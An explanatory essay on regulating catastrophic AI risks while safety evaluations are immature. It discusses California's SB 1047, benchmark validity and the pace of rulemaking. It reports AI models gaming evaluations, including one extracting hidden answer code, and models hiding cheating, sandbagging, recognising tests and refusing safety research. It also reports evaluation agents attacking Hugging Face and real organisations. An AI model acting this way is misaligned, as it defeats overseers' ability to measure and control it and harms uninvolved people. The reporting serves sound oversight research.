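# Regulating catastrophic AI risks while the science of safety evaluation is immature

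## Why is it hard to regulate a danger that cannot yet be measured well?

Frontier AI regulation covers the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time (frontier models) and the companies that train them (frontier developers). Much of it aims to reduce catastrophic risk, which is the risk of mass casualties or very large economic damage from one event or a chain of linked events. Someone might use a model to help make a biological weapon or attack a power grid through its software, or a model might take destructive actions that nobody asked for. Developers and outside testers check for these dangers with safety evaluations, which are tests or studies meant to show what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or whether its safeguards hold. The methods are new, and specialists still disagree about what a result means outside the test. A legislature that wants to make models pass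 a safety test has to choose one despite this disagreement.

On 21 August 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, described this dilemma in a letter to Gavin Newsom, the governor of California (Anthropic, 2024). AI advances so fast, he wrote, that regulation is urgent on some issues, but the same speed means that the methods for reducing the risk keep changing and often resemble "scientific research problems more than they resemble established best practices". He proposed "very adaptable regulation". A law could rely on outside auditors, shape a company's incentives without dictating its behaviour, or require a safety process but leave its content open. Prescriptive rules, which specify exactly what a firm must do, work in mature industries such as aerospace, and he thought they might suit AI in as little as two to three years.

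Amodei also thought that serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years. The two ranges overlap almost entirely, so by his estimates the danger could arrive before the field was ready for firm rules. He attributed the misuse estimate to Anthropic's work with biodefence and cyber experts, but did not explain how he reached either estimate.

### What SB 1047 would have required

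The letter concerned Senate Bill 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco had introduced in the California legislature. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with limited human oversight.

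Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, build the means to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety and security protocol that set out how it would test for critical harm. Before release, it had to run those tests and record them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The bill barred release if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a court could impose a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation.

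SB 1047 combined several legal tools that differ in how firmly they bind and how easy they are to change. The bill itself would have become a statute, which is a law passed by a legislature. A regulation is a binding rule that an agency issues under powers granted by statute and can amend without another legislative vote. California's Government Operations Agency was to issue regulations each year on which models the law covered and how auditors must work. Guidance is an agency's advice on how to comply. The same agency was to publish some each year, which developers had to consider but could depart from. A technical standard is a detailed specification agreed on by a standards body, and it is voluntary unless a law refers to it. SB 1047 referred to standards loosely, by telling developers to consider guidance from "reputable standard-setting organizations". The agency could correct a mistake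 in its guidance by publishing a new document, but correcting one in the statute would require the approval of both houses and the governor.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it, such as whether it can give a novice working help with a pathogen. A propensity evaluation measures what the model tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it deceives the people it works for. A safeguard evaluation checks whether the protections around the model hold against someone trying to break them. SB 1047 did not name a particular test. It relied on capability, requiring developers to assess whether a model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling critical harm. The testing procedure was to cover safeguards "as appropriate". The bill addressed propensity mainly after the fact, by requiring developers to report within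 72 hours if a model's unrequested behaviour had demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

### The quarrel over enforcement before harm

A law can impose duties that apply before harm, such as a speed limit, which drivers can be fined for breaking even if nobody is hurt. It can also impose liability after harm, as when a driver is sued for negligence over a crash. The July 2024 version of SB 1047 relied heavily on duties before harm. It would have created a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, to write guidance, and required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that their models would not cause a catastrophe. The state could have sued for large penalties even if no harm had followed.

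Anthropic (2024) objected to this in a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, citing mainly its own experience. It had spent months drafting a safety framework, a developer's written plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, and found "many ambiguities" when it first applied the plan to a product launch. Anthropic called such plans "wet clay" and warned that if the state prescribed their contents now, officials might be wrong about what prevents catastrophes and might lock the industry into poor practices for the long term.

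It proposed deterrence instead of prescription. Developers would have to publish a plan but could decide what it contained. The state would step in before harm occurred only if a company failed to produce or follow its plan, misrepresented it, or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If a weakness in the plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model.

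The trouble with the first launch is good evidence that a plan written in earnest can fail in places its drafters did not foresee, though that evidence comes from Anthropic, a company the bill would have bound. The remedy, liability after harm, also has a gap. Anthropic counted it as an advantage that sceptics could choose not to guard against catastrophes, "at their own peril". But most of the peril in a mass-casualty event falls on other people, and the damages may exceed what the developer could pay. Liability deters a firm that believes the harm is possible and expects to be solvent when it is sued.

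Wiener accepted much of the criticism. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Nathan Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes. Civil penalties now required actual harm or an imminent threat. The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and gave its main tasks to the Government Operations Agency. Developers no longer had to specify their tests before training began. The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law. This last change is important because assurance about how a model will behave depends on someone being able to measure that, while a court can judge whether a company acted with care even when no test settles the question about the model.

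The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the amendments weakened the bill. Anthropic now judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still disliked the attorney general's power to seek a court order before any harm occurred, and the influence the agency would have over audits. But it thought that a law making developers answer for their protocols would push them to invest in the science of reducing risk, which prescriptive rules lacked.

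The bill passed its final Senate vote by 29 to 9, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also wrote that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied stringent standards to even basic functions. He wanted any solution to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

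The complaint about size was partly about measurement, because cost was a proxy for a danger that nobody could measure directly. Newsom's alternative, regulating by the setting in which a system is used, suits a hiring tool or a medical device but works poorly for a general-purpose model, because a person who wants help with a pathogen can ask for it from anywhere.

In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, and pointed out that voluntary promises are unenforceable and that Congress was paralysed. Calvin, another supporter of the bill, called the veto a gamble with public safety, since catastrophic threats might appear quickly. Wiener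 had a point about the mixed message. His reply on evidence was weaker, because research showing that a danger deserves attention does not show that the available tests can detect it. The better defence was that the bill's duty to record repeatable tests would have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted before legislation. Newsom instead convened an expert working group, and SB 53, a narrower transparency law, followed in 2025.

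### Two older ideas

The dispute resembles a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He called it the dilemma of control, and it is now usually called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can still steer it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, which is close to Amodei's later idea of adaptable regulation.

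Catastrophic risk makes the late side of Collingridge's dilemma worse, because the decisive evidence may be the catastrophe itself. Safety evaluations matter so much because a test that reliably found dangerous abilities before release would give regulators knowledge they would otherwise get only later, which would remove most of the dilemma. Regulating early is also harder than Collingridge's account suggests. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, another sponsor of SB 1047, blamed the bill's veto on the influence of a wealthy technology industry. Whether or not she was right about the cause, AI was already hard to regulate in 2024, while the technology was still young.

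*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, is about the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the law that governs it, so the rules in force tend to fit an earlier state of the technology. Perfect tests would not solve this, because a regulator who knew exactly what a model could do would still need a statute, an agency and a period of rulemaking. SB 1047 moved quickly for a bill of its ambition, but the first agency regulations were not due until 1 January 2027, 28 months after the final vote, when less than eight months of Amodei's one-to-three-year window would have remained.

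Congress has been slower. In August 2024 Anthropic feared that federal action would not come in time. In June 2026 Amodei still described AI as advancing "at a lightning pace" and legislation as something that "moves very slowly" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). At the end of November, Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) reported that legislation in the United States had largely stalled, though a new majority in Congress might change that from January.

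### Whether, when, and whether a test would show it

In much of the argument over SB 1047, people were addressing different questions, because "we don't have the evidence yet" can express doubt about whether the danger is real, when it will come, or whether a test would reveal it. Wiener argued that the danger was real, which Newsom had already granted. Newsom's call for a trajectory analysis was mostly about timing, while Anthropic's objection to prescribed methods was about the tests.

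Whether a danger from AI is real has to be settled separately for each hazard. In July 2024 Anthropic called AI catastrophes "still hypothetical" but expected models to become capable of them in the near future. By June 2026 the company had reported, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that its model Claude Mythos Preview had discovered thousands of high-severity software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. If the report is accurate, it removes most of the doubt about whether AI can find serious software weaknesses at scale. It doesn't show whether anyone will use that ability in a mass-casualty attack, and it provides very little evidence about biological weapons.

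People can be sure that a danger exists without knowing when it will arrive, and Amodei's view of the timing changed. In 2024 he tied prescriptive rules to the maturity of safety practice. In June 2026 he wrote that it was time for binding regulation, on the model of cars, airplanes or drugs, because "the risks are clearly here". The tests had not matured as quickly, and that month Anthropic was still suggesting that policymakers could begin with a lighter touch and adapt as "the evaluation ecosystem matures". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) named testing and auditing among five principles for legislation.

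Regulators also have reason to doubt the tests themselves. The legal scholar Noam Kolt observes in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) that people see only the capabilities they actively test for, so others can go undetected. His examples include an AI agent that unexpectedly learned to deceive its human opponents at the strategy game Diplomacy. How much a passed test should reassure a regulator depends on the share of dangerous models the test catches. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous and that the test never raises a false alarm. If it catches 90 percent of dangerous models, a model that passes has about a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. If it catches 30 percent, the chance is about 7 percent, not far below the 10 percent before testing. The certificate would look the same in both cases, so a regulator who does not know the catch rate cannot tell which figure applies.

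## How much can safety evaluations establish today?

Estimating a test's catch rate is hard because safety evaluations don't directly measure the risks regulators care about. An evaluation might measure the share of virology questions a model answers correctly, when the regulator wants to know how likely someone is to use the model to start an epidemic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a team that included more than 100 independent experts, calls this an "evaluation gap". Pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice.

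*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers usually test whether a model is dangerous. Evaluators work out how the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer takes some precaution, such as withholding it. If the model fails, the developer infers that it probably lacks the dangerous ability. That inference holds only if the evaluators thought of every important route to harm, if a model that can't do the proxy task can't do the real one, and if they saw the model's best performance.

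*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) treats a safety framework as a measurement model, which uses things people can observe to estimate something they can't. Test results are among the observable indicators, and the safety level a developer assigns to an AI model is the estimate of its catastrophic risk. Social scientists judge a measurement model by its validity (whether it reflects what it is supposed to measure) and its reliability (whether it gives consistent results).

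Kasirzadeh found six problems in the first version of Anthropic's framework. It addressed models individually, though several might be dangerous in combination. It covered only catastrophes that a model directly caused, leaving out indirect causes such as an arms race. It set no upper limit on its highest safety level, and it defined a catastrophe by numbers of deaths or dollars without justifying those numbers. It relied on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to look for failures, but no team can try every attack. It also had no way to hold the developer responsible for assigning a model too low a safety level. Only the red-teaming problem concerns the tests themselves, so better tests would not fix the other five.

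### Tests that measure something else

Most of the evidence about validity comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 percent of the articles defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53 percent of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

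A reasonable-looking test can mislead. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A language model might do well on those questions and still struggle with larger numbers, so its score would not predict how it handles ordinary calculations.

The review has limits too. Two experts who coded the same article agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review covered academic benchmarks published up to 2024, and the tests that companies and governments run for dangerous abilities may be better or worse.

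Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Two benchmarks that measure the same property, such as a model's willingness to refuse harmful requests, should rank the models in a similar order. Capability benchmarks with the same label generally did, but for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between benchmarks with the same label were often close to zero or negative. If a law required only "a refusal test", which models looked safe would therefore depend on the test chosen.

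Some benchmarks seem to measure something other than what they are named for. In one example from BBQ, a widely reported bias test, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. A developer could therefore improve a model's BBQ score by making it better at reasoning, without making it less biased.

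When Desai and colleagues compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, the use of another language model as the judge was a better predictor of agreement between benchmarks than their subject was. They caution that weak correlations need not mean bad tests, because a word like "refusal" may cover several distinct qualities. That is a fair defence of the people who built the benchmarks, but a regulator still needs to know which quality a score represents. The benchmarks also used single exchanges, so the results provide little direct evidence about tests in which a model works for hours on a cyberattack.

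Changing how a test presents its tasks can greatly change the result. *LABBench2* (2026), a set of biology research tasks, replaced an easier version. It requires open-ended answers in more realistic settings, where a model may have to find a document or work from a file. Accuracy was 26 to 46 percent lower across models than on the earlier version. The older scores had made the models look more useful in a laboratory than they were, so a regulator relying on them would have overestimated the danger.

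### One model, three time horizons

A result is reliable if another competent evaluator would get roughly the same one. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, showed how far a single set of data can fall short of this standard. In an evaluation published on 26 June, it tried to estimate the 50 percent time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a new flagship model from OpenAI. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time.

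The time horizon estimate depended on how METR scored cheating, meaning exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours).

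Each method has a drawback. Counting an attempt as a failure because the model stole the answer may understate its ability, since it might have been able to solve the task. Counting the attempt as a success rewards the wrong skill. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

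METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it was an expert judgement that a legislature could not easily turn into a pass mark. METR's confidentiality agreement would also have let OpenAI block conclusions based on private information. METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

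Other evaluators have to deal with cheating too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat. AISI reported that the models did not reliably admit it when asked and often left no sign of it in their written reasoning. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for five models on cybersecurity tasks, from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4.

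METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. But AISI found a rate of 12.6 percent in Sol, slightly below that of the older GPT-5.4, though the gap is small enough to be chance. The two organisations used different tasks, and METR believes that the wording of instructions affects how often a model cheats. A measured cheating rate therefore depends partly on the test, which makes it a poor basis for a legal limit until evaluators agree on a common procedure.

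Red-teaming has a similar weakness. Two honest teams could reach different verdicts on the same model because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the result can depend on who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

A low score on a capability test can mean that the model cannot do the task or that the testers did not know how to get it to. Getting the best performance out of a model is called elicitation. A regulator worried about catastrophe wants to know the most a model can do, but a test without good elicitation shows only that the model can do at least as well as it did on the test.

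Barnett and Thiergart think the problem may be manageable when the worry is misuse. Developers can give evaluators more than they give the public, such as a model without safety training and the freedom to train it further. If experts with those advantages cannot get dangerous help from it, an outsider with ordinary access will probably fail too. The problem is harder when the worry is that a model might act on its own, because evaluators then need to know the true limit of its ability, and nobody has shown how to tell when they have reached it.

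Evaluators do get some of this access. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol and let it read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. AISI tests models with some safety filters disabled and a connection to the open internet. But testing under those conditions carries risks. On 28 July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber evaluation. Some of the AI agents being tested had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

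Testing a model without its filters also means testing a system that most people will never use. Such a test can show what a thief could do with a stolen copy, but evaluators have to test the filters separately to learn what an ordinary customer could do.

Even a careful evaluation may understate what a model can do. In experiments, models have sometimes performed worse on evaluations than they do elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. A model's abilities can also grow after the evaluation. Kasirzadeh points out that people can improve a released model by connecting it to other software or letting it use more computing power on each answer.

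### Models that recognise a test

Elicitation is mainly a problem for capability evaluations. Another problem, in tests of what a model tends to do, is that the model may behave well because it has noticed it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues tried to measure it while testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research. They gave four models simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company, with work that might restrict, monitor or replace an AI system. A second model played the users and simulated the computer's responses. In each scenario, the assistant had a chance to do the work badly on purpose.

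The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. But two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to help with the research and often mentioned that they might be in a test. Sonnet mentioned this in 26.5 percent of cases without written reasoning and 36.3 percent with it, and the Opus preview in 12.7 and 17.1 percent. The Opus preview's lower rates are encouraging if it suspected a test less often, but it may simply have been less inclined to say so.

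So the team also showed each model two records of coding work, one from AISI staff using a real coding tool and the other from the simulation, and asked it directly which came from an evaluation. On ordinary tasks the most accurate model was right 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so the simulated workplace was convincing. On the sabotage scenarios, however, the models could tell which record came from the test, so they must have relied heavily on the nature of the task.

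Souly and colleagues argue that a model's suspicion that it is being tested need not invalidate the result. If the model would be equally suspicious of the same task in a real job, its behaviour in the test may still represent its behaviour there. This argument holds when the task itself arouses the suspicion, but not when the model can find a more reliable sign that it is being tested. They accept that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it, and their scenarios could not rule that out.

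When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported this. METR might worry more about a later model that showed much less bad behaviour, because that model could have learned to evade detection. The developer would need to show that training had removed the behaviour rather than just hidden it. METR thinks conventional pre-release tests cannot establish this, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

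### From benchmark to laboratory

Even a valid test of an honest model measures only what happens on a computer. Many of the worst outcomes require people to carry out difficult physical tasks, such as growing cells without contaminating them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that provides the best public evidence on whether AI helps with such tasks.

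The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly split them into two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The main measure was whether they completed three tasks that model the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, and producing a virus of a kind that laboratories use to carry genes.

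Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by about three quarters.

The trial was too small because the work was harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the lower rates they observed, they estimate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, raising that chance to 80 percent would require at least 300 people in each group.

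Other results pointed to a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, reaching 21 of the 22 tracked steps at a higher rate than the others. After seeing the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis makes better use of the data than the main comparison, but it deserves less weight than a test the researchers had committed to in advance.

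The gap between the models' strong benchmark scores and these results has several possible explanations. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and novices may not have known enough to notice. About 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, so they may not have used the model as effectively as they could. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to perform the physical steps.

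The trial doesn't show that the models are safe. It left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder. But it used novices and general-purpose models, whereas a serious attacker might have training and specialised tools, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst case. The models were also at least six months old when the paper appeared in February 2026. The trial is good evidence that a high benchmark score does not translate directly into laboratory success, but a regulator can't learn from it how much help a newer model would give.

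### How much a clean record proves

If a model has a chance *p* of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent, a tester who tries *n* times to make it fail has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of seeing no failures. After *n* trials without a failure, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance equal to 0.05. For large *n*, that value is close to 3/*n*.

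After 300 runs without a failure, a tester can say that the failure rate is probably below 1 percent. But if people make a million requests of the kind tested, a rate just under 1 percent would mean almost 10,000 failures. To support a claim of less than one failure in a million, the tester would need about three million runs without a failure.

Even these figures hold only if the tester notices every failure. If the scoring method catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The trials also have to be independent, and 300 slight variations on ten questions may provide little more information than the ten questions alone.

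The assumption most likely to fail is that the trials resemble real use. Attackers search for requests that work rather than choosing them at random. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers have got past some models' safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Testing three million present-tense requests without a failure would have revealed almost nothing about that weakness. Similarly, if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, a long record without failures is evidence only of a low failure rate in tests.

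In other industries, engineers can support claims of very low failure rates partly by understanding how each component works and breaks. AI researchers mostly cannot do this, because they often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts AI with mature safety-critical industries, where systems often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. Computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

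### What tests can already settle

These problems matter most for claims that a model is safe. It is much easier to show that a model can do something, because one genuine success is enough. For example, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. Once someone has checked that the model did not cheat, such a result shows that it can carry out that attack. Better elicitation cannot overturn the finding. Neither can evaluation awareness, since knowing it is being tested might lead a model to hide its abilities but would not let it complete an attack beyond them.

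Success in a simulated cyberattack may not carry over to a real company, which may have staff watching for intruders when the simulation does not. But the gap between test and reality is smaller than in biology, because simulated and real cyberattacks both happen on computers. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Evaluators cannot ethically run the full task for biological weapons, so they have to rely on questions, harmless substitutes and partial steps.

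Developers already act on evidence that falls short of proof. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said the company was treating GPT-5.6 Sol as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and that the model did not reach that level in AI self-improvement. Treating a model as "High" lets a company apply stricter safeguards without claiming that its tests have settled whether the model is that capable. In 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their new models would help novices make weapons. Anthropic has used the term "zone of ambiguity" for cases where tests can neither establish nor rule out a danger.

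A positive result, meaning that the model showed a dangerous capability, is a better reason for a regulator to impose a duty than a negative result is to lift one. Negative results are still useful when the model falls far short of the task after evaluators have seriously tried to elicit its best work. Regulators most need negative results when a model is close to a dangerous level of capability, but that is also when those results are least informative.

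### What a mature measurement science would have

In a mature field, researchers agree on what they are measuring and know roughly how large their errors are. Independent groups can repeat important results, and researchers have shown that the tests predict the outcomes people care about. AI evaluation has made uneven progress towards these standards.

There is still only weak agreement on how to define the quantities that evaluations measure. METR's time horizon uses a unit that anyone can understand, but its result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows that the estimate also needs an agreed rule for handling cheating. Bean and colleagues published a checklist for designing benchmarks, in which they recommend defining what is being measured and controlling for unrelated skills. In May 2026 AISI announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to work together on best practices in evaluation and share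 research findings. This could lead to common methods, though a technical standard would take further work.

Evaluators have become more open about error. METR published all three of its estimates rather than only the usual one, and AISI now measures cheating as a subject in its own right. But there is still no estimate of the share of dangerous models that evaluations catch. One way to estimate it would be to train models with a known dangerous tendency or a hidden ability, give them to evaluators who do not know which models those are, and count how many they find. The result would apply only to the kinds of danger the organisers thought to plant, but it would be better than no estimate.

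Replication is easiest for public benchmarks. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with earlier results from HELM, a large benchmark study. On ten benchmarks the average correlation was 0.74, which is fairly strong. On four that required an answer in an exact format it was only 0.25, probably because HELM's prompts had included worked examples and theirs did not. The comparison is rough because it covered only three models, but it suggests that small differences in procedure can change a ranking. The team has released its data. The most important safety tests are harder for outsiders to repeat because they may depend on private versions of a model. Even AISI did not have GPT-5's full chain of thought for its sabotage study.

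Prediction is the weakest area. Researchers can check tests against less severe outcomes, since they can't wait for enough catastrophes to compare with the scores. They can measure how far a novice gets in a laboratory, for example, or whether a model can break into a well-defended network with the owner's permission. The trial by Hong and colleagues did this for biology, with registered plans and assessors who did not know which participants had used AI. Larger trials with current models, run alongside the benchmarks developers already use, would show whether higher benchmark scores go with greater success in the laboratory.

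## Do the risks arrive faster than rules can be made?

Better safety evaluations will take years to develop. Whether regulators can wait for them depends on how quickly models gain dangerous abilities and how quickly governments can make rules. Measurements of both speeds exist, but none is precise.

### How fast models are improving

The usual measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which METR found hard to estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though a revision in March lowered the time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent.

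AISI measures time horizons for cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website, but requires a model to succeed 80 percent of the time rather than half. In November 2025 it estimated that these time horizons were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump. Using METR's results on software tasks, also at 80 percent reliability, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included.

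These estimates rest on little data for the longest tasks. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and most of the task lengths are experts' guesses rather than timings. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, because without the limit the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. But the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. Four to five months is a fair reading of the period since late 2024, though that period is much shorter than the six years behind the seven-month figure.

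AISI also saw rapid progress in its multi-step simulated attacks, which it calls cyber ranges. In its latest round, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. According to an earlier AISI report quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. The latest gains came from a newer version of a model AISI had already tested, so a regulator that tested only products with new names would have missed them.

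OpenAI's classifications changed quickly too. Under the safety framework it adopted in 2025, "High" roughly means that a model makes existing kinds of severe harm easier, and "Critical" that it could open up new kinds. GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first launch OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). Just under seven months later, on 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The interval is only a rough guide to the speed of progress, because both labels are OpenAI's judgements about its own products and the first was a precaution.

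By then, harm had also occurred outside the laboratory. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked. The attack hit an organisation that had not agreed to be a target, though the intrusion was far less serious than a catastrophe.

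### How long rules take

In the United States, an agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and then issue a final version, which opponents can challenge in court. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) describes a study by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that an economically significant rule took about two and a half years from its first listing on the government's regulatory agenda, and almost four years at the Environmental Protection Agency.

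Workplace safety rules take much longer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) reports that the standards took an average of 93 months to issue, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. On average, 39 of those months fell between the proposal and the final rule, so more than half the time passed before the public saw a draft. Experts and officials blamed growing procedural requirements, shifting priorities and demanding court review for the delays.

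OSHA is an extreme example. Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* disputes the common view that procedure has made all federal rulemaking very slow. It found that rules took a median of 13 months, although some that agencies issued almost immediately lowered that figure. The median was just over a year at the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. OSHA's rules took far longer, which Cato attributes partly to predictable opposition from industry. A rule restraining some of the world's richest companies would probably provoke opposition too, but an AI regulator would not necessarily have to follow OSHA's procedures.

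Legislatures can also speed up an agency. OSHA took about 55 months to issue a standard when a statute or court order set a timetable, roughly half as long as it did otherwise. Only nine standards had such timetables, and Congress had exempted at least three of the nine from some of the usual procedures, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

Technical standards are no quicker to produce. The International Organization for Standardization says a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. The standards body has to find experts, get them to agree on a draft and consult its national members, and disagreement at any stage adds time.

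### Europe's late standards

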